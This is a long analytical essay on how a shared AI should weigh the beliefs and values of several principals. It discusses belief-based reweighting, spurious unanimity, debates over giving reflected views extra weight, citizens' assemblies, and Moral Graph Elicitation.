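Even with full disclosure, Alice and Bob want the cake bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. His main example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group dislikes the country's old way of life and expects the bridge to end it. The other values that way of life and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their shared wish as a reason to pay for the bridge, because their reasons for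 wanting it conflict.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker case. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each must be more than five-sixths sure that he will win. They cannot both be right, and if they had similar beliefs they would not fight.

A rule for sharing power can win support in the same way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a group choosing a voting rule for an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of the voters are on their side, so everyone backs a two-thirds rule. If A and B agree to let forecasts change their weights, each may expect to take influence from the other.

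Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a test for such cases in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong. But when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They therefore count a deal as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single set of beliefs could justify it to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above 2/3, Bob gains only if the chance of green is above 2/3, and no single belief can satisfy both conditions.

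Shifting weights in the fund also fails. If A and B shared a belief about the weather, whatever it was, both would prefer the average of the possible splits to a gamble between them, because their returns diminish. No average split can be better for both than the present 40, because 40 lies between their ideals of 60 and 20.

In their 2004 paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler offer another way to combine the beliefs and values of principals who disagree. They require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs a weighted sum of individual beliefs. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on values.

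An AI built this way could learn from the ten events without giving A more power. Suppose it starts with equal credence in the two forecasters. After eight of the ten events occur, Bayes' rule raises its credence in A's forecaster to 0.71, the same figure as before, and it puts the chance of the next event at about 0.74. But A's values still have a weight of 0.5, and nature still gets 40. The principals give up a bet they both wanted, and in return, better AI gives A more influence over the shared AI's predictions but not over its goals.

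Other economists had shown that no method can respect every unanimous preference, maintain one consistent set of beliefs and one of values, and avoid making one person a dictator in some respect. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of result to people with less precise beliefs. The result doesn't apply to Critch and Russell's AI because the imaginary coin ties each principal's beliefs to its values, so the AI never holds beliefs and values separately. But when one principal keeps predicting better than the other, as in the 50 events, the policy still ends up serving almost only that principal.

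### Consent given with weaker AI

One reply to the charge of spurious unanimity is that the principals agreed to the bet. Mongin's argument concerns an observer who must decide what society should prefer, and he distinguishes preferring something from deciding on it. He thinks spurious unanimity probably poses a problem for the principle that citizens' decisions are legitimate, but not one serious enough to call that principle into question. Gilboa and colleagues likewise say that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify a duel, but they do not argue that the duel should not take place. Critch goes further and says that players who refuse to let the weights shift forgo gains that both could see.

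On this view, a principal that loses weight cannot complain that somebody ranked its values below the winner's, because it knew the other side's beliefs, thought them wrong, and accepted the stakes. This reply works only for the principals who signed the agreement. If the AI's decisions affect other people, a company that builds the AI or a government that licenses it cannot justify the arrangement to them by pointing out that the principals all wanted it.

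The consent reply is even weaker when the principals had unequal AI help. By its own forecast, B has about a 17% chance of losing weight over the ten events, but the true chance is about 68%. Whether B's consent was fair depends on what it knew. If B had seen A's forecasts and the forecaster's record and still distrusted them, it made an ordinary bet. If A concealed its advantage, it exploited B's ignorance, and the theorem, which assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs, cannot justify the result. B might not have discovered the gap on its own, since people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

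The principals could deal with this by giving both sides the same forecasts, and time to study them, before they agree to shift any weights. If the two sides then agree, they have no reason to bet, and B keeps its influence. If they still disagree and bet, the loser will at least have had the same information as the winner. But a principal with fewer skilled staff could understand the forecasts less well and consent to a bet that it would have refused with better advice.

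### An agent that switches goals

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the theorem. It moves around a small grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach another goal and believes the ice makes a fifth of its moves go wrong.

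In a world where moves always succeed, the agent started towards principal 2's goal. Each successful move raised principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by a factor of 1/0.8. After eight successes, which raised the relative weight by a factor of about 6, the agent turned and went to principal 1's goal. In a slippery world, the agent's first move went wrong. Principal 1 had called that impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once, and no later observation could have restored it. This makes overconfidence especially risky for principals with unequal AI, because an adviser that encourages its user to call an event certain could cause that user to lose all influence in a single step.

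NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the referees' reports. One referee called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often seem to prefer a fairer arrangement to one that favours somebody else. This referee also noted that principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. Another referee liked that principals gain by supplying an accurate model of the world, because this would remove the temptation to cheat.

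The cake example suggests that the temptation to misreport beliefs remains. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red but claims to be 50% sure. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, which is just high enough for the robot to halve the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects 29, compared with 27 if she had been honest. By his own beliefs, Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split. Critch lists this incentive among the problems that a satisfactory method would have to solve.

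Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's route to estimate the reward that the losing principal would still expect. In the world where moves always succeed, principal 2 expected a good result until the agent turned, and then its expectation fell sharply. They warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

A losing principal could also ask to reopen the agreement. If B's weight has fallen to 0.29, B has every reason to ask to renegotiate from equal weights and to threaten to leave if A refuses. The gains Critch and Russell describe depend on the principals upholding the contract after the AI has settled their bets. If A expects B to reopen it after every loss, A cannot count on keeping the influence it wins, so the bet is worth less to A from the start.

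## Should reflected views count for more than unreflected ones?

Critch and Russell's rule shifts weight without anyone ranking the principals' values. An early reflector may want more weight for having thought harder about what matters, but the rule cannot give it weight for that reason. This request is easy to confuse with a more modest one, that the AI should serve the reflector's new view instead of its old one.

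### Replacing a view and outweighing someone else's

In the fund for nature and medicine, A's position moved from 0.8 to 0.6. Few people would want the AI to keep serving A's old position. They might hesitate if somebody had manipulated A, or if A had bound itself in advance, as principals do under Critch and Russell's rule. Otherwise the AI should use 0.6, because A has the right to decide its own aims.

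A's reflection doesn't settle how much B's aims should count. Raising A's weight from 1/2 to 2/3 takes influence away from B, whose only failing is that it has not yet reflected. A has to explain why its own thinking justifies that loss.

This distinction is less clear when a principal is a group. Suppose B is a state that invites 200 randomly chosen citizens to study the fund, and they move from 0.2 to 0.5. If the government adopts 0.5, the other principals see B as having simply replaced its old view. Within B, however, the opinions of 200 people have displaced those of millions who never attended. Political theorists have long argued about this kind of displacement, and most of the arguments for and against giving reflection extra weight come from them.

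### The case for extra weight

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that nearly every adult should have a vote, but that some people should have more votes than others. He thought people are degraded by having no say in decisions about their own lives, but not insulted by having fewer votes than somebody with better judgment. He argued that when two business partners disagree, justice doesn't require them to treat both opinions as equally valuable.

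Mill wanted to base extra votes on signs of education, not on wealth. He suggested giving more votes to foremen than to labourers, and more to members of the professions and university graduates, with an open examination so that poor people could also qualify. But he held that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. British law let university graduates cast a second vote in special university constituencies until Parliament abolished them in an act of 1948.

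A second line of argument starts from what people would want if they thought better. Harsanyi, whose theorem gives the weighted sum, wanted to count people's "true" preferences rather than whatever they happened to prefer. These are the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable frame of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal for AI in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

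The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason about ethics and change their minds. If there are no moral facts to discover, those systems should act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose that, after such reflection, 50% of humanity would judge populations by their total welfare, 30% would hold some version of the view that only effects on particular people matter, and 20% would count an extra life as good only above a certain level of welfare. The parliament's seats would be split in the same proportions.

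These proposals give early reflectors less support than they might seem to. In that parliament, each person still contributes one equal share, and reflection changes only which theory the share supports. In the fund example, an idealised-preference theory would replace B's position of 0.2 with whatever B would want after reflecting. Nobody knows what that is, and giving A extra weight is a good substitute only if reflection would bring B closer to A. Philosophers dispute whether it would.

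The political scientist James Fishkin uses Deliberative Polls to measure people's views after reflection instead of guessing at them. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend or so. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. Because the sample resembled the public at the start, Fishkin takes its later answers as evidence of what the public would think under good conditions for thinking.

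In one of his examples, the Japanese government was considering in 2011 whether to replace its state pension with individual investment funds. Ordinary polls showed close to 70% support. In the Deliberative Poll, support fell from 69% to 29% after participants considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. More of them also came to favour a higher consumption tax to pay for the existing pension. The government eventually adopted the same reasoning.

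Mill wanted to give more votes to people he considered better judges. Fishkin instead draws his participants by lot and treats their views as a guide to what everyone else would think, so any authority the sample has comes from the whole public.

### What makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants Mill's premise that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them any right to do so. He replies to those who claim power because of their superior knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat without having the authority to enforce that diet.

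Estlund's test is whether every reasonable point of view could accept the arrangement. He thinks any list of the wise would fail, because reasonable people would dispute who belongs on it. Unequal votes depend on comparing people's wisdom, which equal votes avoid, so whoever proposes unequal votes has to defend the comparison. In the fund, B can admit that careful thought generally improves judgment and still reasonably doubt that A's months with an AI adviser were the right kind of careful thought.

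Estlund also worries that the qualified group may be unrepresentative. University graduates in Mill's Britain were overwhelmingly rich men, and the prejudices of their class might have cancelled any benefit of their education. Organisers could correct for a known imbalance by giving more votes to educated women or educated workers, much as pollsters adjust an unbalanced sample. But he points out that the group may also be skewed by features nobody has identified, which organisers can't correct for. Mill's limit on plural votes prevents the educated from outvoting everybody else, but it doesn't remove a bias that shifts every result slightly.

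Early reflectors are especially open to this objection. Some of the things that set them apart, such as wealth or connections to AI companies, are easy to see. A hidden bias in their advisers, like the pull towards personal concerns that Rahman and colleagues measured, would be much harder to find. If A reflected with the help of a system that had such a bias, A's new position might come from the system's tendencies as well as A's own thought, and A could not tell the difference.

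Even when nobody is biased, there is another reason to doubt idealised values. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for you is what you would value after ideal reflection. You could read the arguments in a different order, think for a year or a million years, or alter your own mind along the way, and these processes might leave you with different values. If no fact independent of your attitudes makes one process right, you have to choose between them, and that choice expresses your current values.

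Carlsmith's concern is about a single person, but it also applies to two principals. Suppose A says that its view is the one B would reach on reflection. A has then chosen the kind of reflection as well as its result, and B might have chosen a different kind. The appeal to B's idealised values gives B a reason to accept A's view only if B accepts the idealisation.

### Lafont and Fishkin on binding the public

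Random selection answers some of Estlund's worries, since nobody has to decide who is wise. But Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting the conclusions of randomly chosen groups, or minipublics, bind citizens who did not take part would make a political system less democratic, even if it led to better policies.

Supporters like minipublics because they filter out uninformed opinion and also mirror the population. Lafont thinks nobody can rely on both features at once to justify giving minipublics binding power. If decision quality is what counts, there is no special reason for the group to resemble the public. Organisers could add foreign experts or leave out citizens who are likely to be biased, as courts do when selecting juries. And if considered judgments deserve to override raw ones, it is unclear why the public should be allowed to vote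 in elections at all.

The group resembles the public only until it deliberates. Afterwards its members know more and many have changed their minds, as intended. This is a problem if the group's views count because it resembles the public. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to present the members' new opinions as the voice of the people, particularly when the people are on record as disagreeing.

Citizens who stayed at home also cannot know whether the minipublic's majority shares their values. Some participants heard the same evidence and ended up in the minority, and an absent citizen might have joined them. Someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty relief, she says, cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Citizens could read the minipublic's materials and work out which side they would have taken, but then they would be relying on their own judgment instead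 of the majority's.

Fishkin had written that a Deliberative Poll changes the views of a small sample and leaves the rest of the population largely untouched. Lafont replied that this was the problem with it, but Fishkin thinks it solves a dilemma for governments. He argues that most people have little reason to study complicated policies, so a government that follows ordinary polls is following impressions of headlines, while one that ignores them is ignoring the public. A minipublic shows the government what people think once they have had a chance to consider the issue.

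He compares the choice to a jury that votes once before the trial and again after it, where nobody would convict on the first vote. He also denies that the public has to follow a minipublic blindly, since its reasons can be explained. In Japan, for example, anyone could see that participants had turned against private pensions because of the risk.

The jury comparison is of limited help. The same twelve people cast both votes, and no one outside the courtroom lost a vote. When one group changes its mind in a Deliberative Poll, other people have to live with the result. Jurors also mainly decide what happened, whereas a vote on pensions depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which well-informed people can disagree about.

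Lafont (2020) replied to Fishkin and other critics in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* by defining "blind deference" more precisely. In her political sense, you defer blindly when you have no reason to expect the other party to decide as you would if you had thought about the issue with the relevant information. A citizen who knows nothing about pension finance can vote with a party whose aims she shares without deferring blindly. But she does defer blindly if she accepts whatever the majority of a minipublic decides, because for all she knows the decision could go either way.

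Deference can still be blind when there are good reasons for it. The philosopher Robert Goodin describes a citizen who accepts majority decisions because he is convinced majorities are the most likely to be right. Lafont answers that right decisions might still conflict with his aims, and that he has agreed to obey them anyway. She adds that consent is not enough, because citizens who authorise a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could revoke the decision later.

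This rests on a claim about what it takes to adopt a decision as your own. Suppose a minipublic approves gene editing of human embryos. It might have thought the technique harmless, or it might have thought the lives saved would outweigh the harm. The two reasons have different implications for other cases. If you have heard only the verdict, you can obey it, but you don't know which of your other beliefs it should change. The same would be true of B if it learned only that reflective principals prefer 60 for nature. It would not know how to apply the lesson to next year's fund or to a different question.

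Decisions that the public has not thought through may also be fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where mild sentences work well until an offender who received one commits a horrific crime, and politicians compete to demand harsher punishment. Pettit would hand sentencing to a commission that includes ordinary citizens and experts. Lafont objects that the story is plausible in the United States but not in Europe, where large majorities firmly oppose the death penalty and politicians could not easily stir them up. Persuading only a few people leaves everyone else open to manipulation and to resentment at having been bypassed.

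Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which the government would pay citizens to discuss the issues in local gatherings of about 500. Fishkin is also working with a team at Stanford University on an automated moderator that could run such discussions online at much lower cost. Lafont finds Deliberation Day potentially very desirable, since nobody would have to defer to a deliberation they had missed. She and Fishkin disagree about the years before that, when a few people have deliberated and most have not. The same situation would arise if some people had AI-assisted reflection earlier than others.

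### Deferring in part

Several writers think deference can be a matter of degree. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that legitimacy is always a matter of degree, because no democracy fully achieves any of its ideals. She does not regard citizens' deference to a minipublic as blind if they choose to give it some power, can watch how it uses that power, and can take it back. She agrees that minipublics should be almost entirely advisory for now, because nobody has enough experience with them.

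André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, who study deliberation, propose rules for when a citizen should rely on a minipublic. If a large majority of it confirms what she already thought, she can accept its recommendation without further research. If it contradicts her, or if she is ambivalent, she should look at other sources or at the group's arguments. A close vote, such as 52%, should prompt her to pay attention but isn't a reason to follow the recommendation. People with strong convictions will probably get little from the exercise either way. In an experiment by Goldberg, participants preferred recommendations backed by more than 60% to ones that had only just passed, but a majority of 90% did not strengthen that preference further.

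Lafont finds this advice sensible but says it hardly involves deference, since citizens make up their own minds in every case that matters. The harder case is someone with no opinion who votes as the minipublic recommends. She imagines a policy that would have won 65% of the vote in a referendum but gets 80% because passive voters copied the minipublic. Opponents would then face what looks like overwhelming public support, though many of the supporters had not thought about the policy.

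The same inflation could occur in a shared AI. If several principals without the means to reflect each gave part of their weight to A, the shared target might seem to be based on broad agreement when it was based on A's view, counted several times.

Lafont would rather use minipublics to prompt public debate than to settle it. A minority that has failed to persuade the country could point to a representative sample that came to agree with it after hearing the evidence. Where a minipublic agrees with public opinion but the law conflicts with both, citizens would have grounds to ask why the political system isn't responding. Her example is background checks on gun sales in the United States, which 85% of the population supports but the legislature has not passed. On subjects that most people have never considered, such as trade agreements negotiated in secret, a minipublic could identify the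 decisions that deserve a public debate.

Lafont accepts assemblies that citizens themselves initiate and that have the power to decide which of the citizens' proposals go on to parliament. She rejects letting a minipublic's decisions become law without going through the wider public. Christiano (2020), in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, thinks her arguments against government by randomly selected citizens are good but not sufficient to show why we should reject it.

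If the fund followed her approach, A would present its reasons at the reopening, and B would have to answer them. A's weight would not change. This is slower than reweighting, and it does not help if the AI has to spend the money tomorrow. But B would hear an argument it can use later instead of losing a vote.

### When deliberated proposals went to the voters

Some governments have tried a compromise in which a citizens' assembly makes a proposal and the whole electorate decides. These cases show how much authority people who have not deliberated give to those who have.

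In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia brought together 160 citizens to consider how it elects its legislature. Nearly all were chosen by taking one man and one woman from each electoral district. After months of study and public hearings, they recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several of them. Ontario held a similar assembly in 2006 and 2007 with 103 citizens, one from each district. They proposed a mixed system, in which some seats go to parties to bring their share of seats closer to their share of the vote. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent part of 2016 and 2017 considering the article of the constitution that severely restricted abortion.

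| Assembly | Vote in the assembly | Vote in the referendum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 146 to 7 for the new system | 57.7% in favour (2005) | Failed, because it needed 60% |
| Ontario | 94 to 8 for the new system | 36.9% in favour (2007) | Failed |
| Ireland | 87% against keeping the article unchanged | 66.4% for repeal (2018) | Passed |

In both British Columbia and Ontario, more than nine in ten assembly members supported their assembly's proposal, which was far less popular with the public. Many voters knew little about what they were deciding. Shortly before the vote in Ontario, pollsters found that a large share of the public knew nothing about the proposed system. Researchers who surveyed voters in British Columbia found that those who knew about the assembly, and knew that it was made up of ordinary citizens, were more likely to vote for its proposal.

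That finding gives some support to both sides. Fishkin's allies can say that voters were willing to trust a deliberating group of people like themselves once they had heard of it. Lafont can say that voting yes for that reason is the kind of deference she criticises. The trust did not last. When British Columbia put the same system to voters again in 2009, only 39% supported it.

Ireland's vote for change probably owed more to an existing shift in public opinion than to voters coming round to the assembly's view. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly seems to have mattered mainly to politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and now had evidence that ordinary citizens would support a change after hearing both sides. Lafont recommends a similar use of assemblies where policy has fallen behind public opinion.

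Another Irish case gives reason to doubt that the method is reliable. After a later assembly on gender equality, the government proposed constitutional amendments on the family and on care, and voters rejected both by large margins in March 2024. The government's wording on care was weaker than the assembly had asked for, so the result is an imperfect test of the assembly's influence.

All of these votes involved a single electorate with a shared constitution and a free press, and Canadians lost nothing irreplaceable by keeping their old voting system. Principals of a shared AI may have much less reason to trust one another. If randomly chosen citizens who agreed by 146 to 7 could not persuade enough of their neighbours, an early reflector should not expect late reflectors to follow it just because it has thought about the question longer.

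### Would people accept the results of reflection?

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, working under the AI researcher Beth Barnes, surveyed about 1,000 US workers, asking more directly whether they would accept the outcome of a reflective process even if it went against them. They wanted to know whether an AI could help carry out a procedure for settling moral disagreements, since people are unlikely to agree on the answers.

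Respondents disagreed about the answers. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. Many said they would not change their minds even if important facts turned out to be different, for instance if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change a given moral view in the next ten years.

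The researchers then asked people how far they agreed, for each of seven procedures, that a good social policy is one that results from it. The procedures included democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking for a long time, and asking friends and family. Respondents rated each procedure as it is now, and then in an imagined future society where everyone is well educated, benevolent and cleverer than today's cleverest people. They then rated each procedure again, assuming that this society had reached the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion.

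Agreement was highest for the future society, lower when the result went against the respondent, and lower still when the subject was abortion. Even then, people on average agreed with every procedure except the one involving friends and family. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that people would support an AI that followed a reflective procedure instead of anyone's present beliefs.

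They acknowledge weaknesses in their survey. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Most respondents also expected each procedure to produce results slightly closer to their own view, and the more they expected this, the more they tended to like the procedure, although the correlations were all below 0.5. The sample did not represent the country, and the questionnaire did not mention AI. When the same team asked about AI in a later survey, respondents again seemed open to reflective procedures.

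Most respondents thought they had spent at least an average amount of time on moral questions and had thought about them at least as deeply as other people. This result matters more for early reflectors than the researchers suggest. If principals are like this, nearly all of them will claim the extra weight that a rule gives to those who have reflected more, including some who have hardly begun to reflect.

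The team also ran a second survey, designed to make the first result fail. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, the paper on both surveys, reports that the findings held up under ordinary wording but weakened when the questions specified, for example, that the people making the decision had the opposite moral or political beliefs. This is much closer to B's situation, because B would be deferring to A, which already disagrees with it about the fund, rather than to a benevolent future society or a procedure in which B had a part.

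### Random samples and early reflectors

Fishkin can say what the public would think only because he chooses his participants at random. They start with the same spread of opinions as everyone else, so a change among them is evidence of how others would change. Early reflectors are instead people who have money, skilled staff, a good AI system or an unusual interest in the question, and any of these could affect their conclusions. Even a perfect record of A's reasoning would show what happens when someone like A, starting from 0.8, thinks about nature and medicine, but would be little evidence of what happens when someone starts from 0.2.

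Early reflectors are not chosen by lottery, so their claim to extra weight resembles Mill's argument more than Fishkin's, and Estlund's worry about unmeasured skew fully applies. Lafont's criticism also becomes stronger, because members of a minipublic at least resembled the public before they deliberated, whereas A did not resemble B even before reflecting.

Other parts of the debate apply less easily to a shared AI. Lafont is concerned with laws that the state imposes on people who cannot opt out. A government that signs an agreement to share an AI has consented and may be able to withdraw its consent, so it gives up less independence by deferring to A. This is little help to a principal with a poor disagreement point, which may have no good alternative. Giving A extra weight is also milder than giving it the power to decide. If A's weight rises to 2/3, B's wishes still shift the fund towards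 medicine, whereas citizens on the losing side of a binding vote get nothing.

Under Lafont's definition of blind deference, an early reflector can still earn extra weight. Deference is not blind if you have some reason to expect the other party's decisions to match those you would make after informed thought. The accuracy argument for extra weight depends on almost the same condition, but Lafont requires B, the one deferring, to have the reason, so A's confidence that B will eventually agree does not count.

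B could look for such a reason by giving a random sample of its own citizens time, evidence and AI help. Suppose they begin at 0.2, like the rest of the country, and finish at 0.35. B has now learned that its people would probably move more than a third of the way to A's position, which is enough to justify raising A's weight to 2/3. But B would no longer need to raise it, because if its government adopted 0.35 as its position, equal weights would give nature 47.5, slightly more than the 46.7 from reweighting. If the sample moved to 0.1 instead, B would know that extra weight for A would have been a mistake. In both cases A's influence stays the same, and the citizens of B who were not in the sample can raise Lafont's objection with their own government.

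## Can a procedure tell which revised views deserve more influence?

A principal that asks for extra weight because it has reflected is vouching for itself. Other people could judge the change instead, including people whose views have stayed the same. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed a procedure that works this way, called Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted a set of chatbot values that a whole population could endorse, and tried the procedure on 500 Americans.

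### From a slogan to a values card

Each participant first picks a question someone might ask ChatGPT. In the trial, the questions were what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how a parent can make a ten-year-old do his homework, and what weapons the 6 January rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

People usually answer with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so, and what that person pays attention to when making such a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things people attend to when choosing, provided that attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, checking that the two of you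 can talk intimately there expresses a value, but checking that it is open does not.

The chatbot writes the result as a values card, with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to look out for. The participant can ask it to change the card. Another prompt merges cards that express the same value in different words. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

One published interview shows how this step can lose a participant's reservation. The participant, a Christian, began by saying that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant at college and being frightened and mostly concerned with herself. The chatbot offered her a card called Religious Adherence, with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow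 religions she considered false. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, although the exercise was meant to find values for everyone. She finally accepted it "only with fellow Christians", but the published card omits that condition. A principal of a shared AI could similarly lose a reservation it cared about.

### How a card gains influence

GPT-4 then looks for pairs of cards in which one might be a better version of the other, and writes short stories about people who used to live by one and now live by the other. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, either because the first makes clear what mattered about the second or because it balances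 the second against something else that matters.

For the parent's question, one participant's card, Inspiring Discipline, had ChatGPT look for role models and strategies that instil discipline. Another, Igniting Curiosity, had it look for moments when somebody's eyes light up with interest. GPT-4 first proposed that both cards reflected a wish for achievement and personal growth. It then proposed that the second card clarified the first, because curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone, and rewrote the items on the discipline card to match. The finished story describes someone who forced themselves to stick to routines until they were exhausted, then found themselves reading about astronomy for hours without effort. Participants agreed that this person had become wiser, so the graph records that Igniting Curiosity is wiser than Inspiring Discipline when motivation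 is the issue.

Formally, a moral graph is G = (S, C, U, V, E). S is the set of scenarios, such as the parent's question, and C is the set of contexts within them, such as "when motivation is an issue". U is the set of participants, and V is the set of values on their cards. E is the set of edges, which each point from one value to another that voters consider wiser in a particular context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the same trial, says that the team drew an edge only when most voters agreed and few thought it should point the other way. Of 71 candidate edges with enough votes, the team dropped two because voters disagreed about the direction.

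To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It models a reader who starts at a random card, follows edges to wiser cards, and occasionally restarts at a random card. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. Suppose voters judge card Y wiser than three others, and a fifth card, Z, wiser than Y. With the usual 15% chance of restarting at each step, Z scores 0.38 and Y scores 0.34, even though Y won three comparisons and Z only one, because a reader who reaches Y moves on to Z unless they restart.

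The trial used a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 edges. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 75% said they gained respect for the other participants.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the graph favors the values of people with relevant experience. They found 60 interviews about the abortion question in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants expressed 20 different values, and the most common was Informed Autonomy, which appeared in 22% of the interviews. As votes accumulated, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The result is encouraging for the hope that a procedure can find good judgment without first deciding who has it, but it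 concerns a single value that about 13 people expressed.

### Early and late reflectors in the graph

MGE gives no person extra weight. An early reflector's new value becomes more influential only if other people consider the move to it an improvement. This partly answers Lafont's objection to blind deference, because the people who defer have judged a reason for the change and not just been told the conclusion.

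The procedure judges only some changes in values. In the parenting case, participants rated neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as better, and Klingefjord and colleagues call a move from one to the other a shift in focus, not a gain in wisdom. Caring about forests and caring about patients look like a similar pair. If A and B ran their fund for nature and medicine this way, the graph might contain no edge between the two causes, and they would need another rule to divide the money. Under MGE, a principal can therefore get credit for coming to understand one of its existing values better. MGE helps less when an ultimate value has changed, which is also the change other principals find hardest to check.

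The result also depends on who takes part. Klingefjord and colleagues do not know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. Somebody would also have to decide how many participants each principal of a shared AI sends. If A sent 400 people and B sent 100, A's people could supply the majority for almost any edge, so the principals would again be negotiating over weights when they negotiated how many people each could send.

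MGE helps late reflectors get good cards, since everyone has the same interviewer. In the 2023 report, 71% of participants said that the process had clarified their thinking. But a participant with a better AI system at home could rehearse the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are hard to fabricate because only people who live by a value know what it leads them to notice. This defence was stronger before language models could list what someone with a given value would notice, and in MGE a language model writes all of these lists. The designers claim robustness only against well-meaning people who repeat slogans, and leave sophisticated bad actors to later work.

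A dishonest principal might do better to manipulate the stories. PageRank passes a chain of endorsements on to the card at its end, so adding one edge from the current winner to another card can make that card the winner. Few people decide each edge. If all 500 participants judged three stories, the 100 edges received an average of at most 15 judgments each. GPT-4 also writes the stories to make a change look like a gain. It could easily write about someone who followed every passing interest, finished nothing, and then found fulfilment in a routine. The astronomy story is about an adult with a hobby, so it is a poor guide to helping a boy who won't do his homework. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. Researchers could test this by writing an equally good story for each direction and showing the two to different groups.

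The evidence that late reflectors can recognise a gain they have not made themselves is a figure that the designers describe inconsistently. According to the main text of their paper, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise. They were asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said it had. An appendix reports the same result as 89% of those with a less wise value endorsing the wiser one ahead of their own. These are different claims, because people can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result. Only the appendix's version would show that people recognise wisdom they lack, and answers to the question in the main text do not support it.

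### What *Full-Stack Alignment* adds

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places MGE in a larger programme. MGE's three designers are among the paper's more than thirty authors, who argue that the usual ways of representing what people want leave out too much. A ranking of preferences looks the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or under social pressure, and a written principle such as "the AI should be fun" can mean almost anything. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values anyone should hold.

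Edelman and colleagues want a model that can distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse after further thought from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. One way is to accept a new value only if it can be shown to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission or explaining when honesty should give way to tact. They also suggest that AI representatives could use moral graphs to act for citizens when events move too fast for a vote.

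They report no new trial of MGE and rely mainly on the original 500-person study as evidence for it. They list "still mostly theoretical" as one weakness of their approach. Their open questions include how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation, and how to stop AI negotiators "who falsely claim principled commitments".

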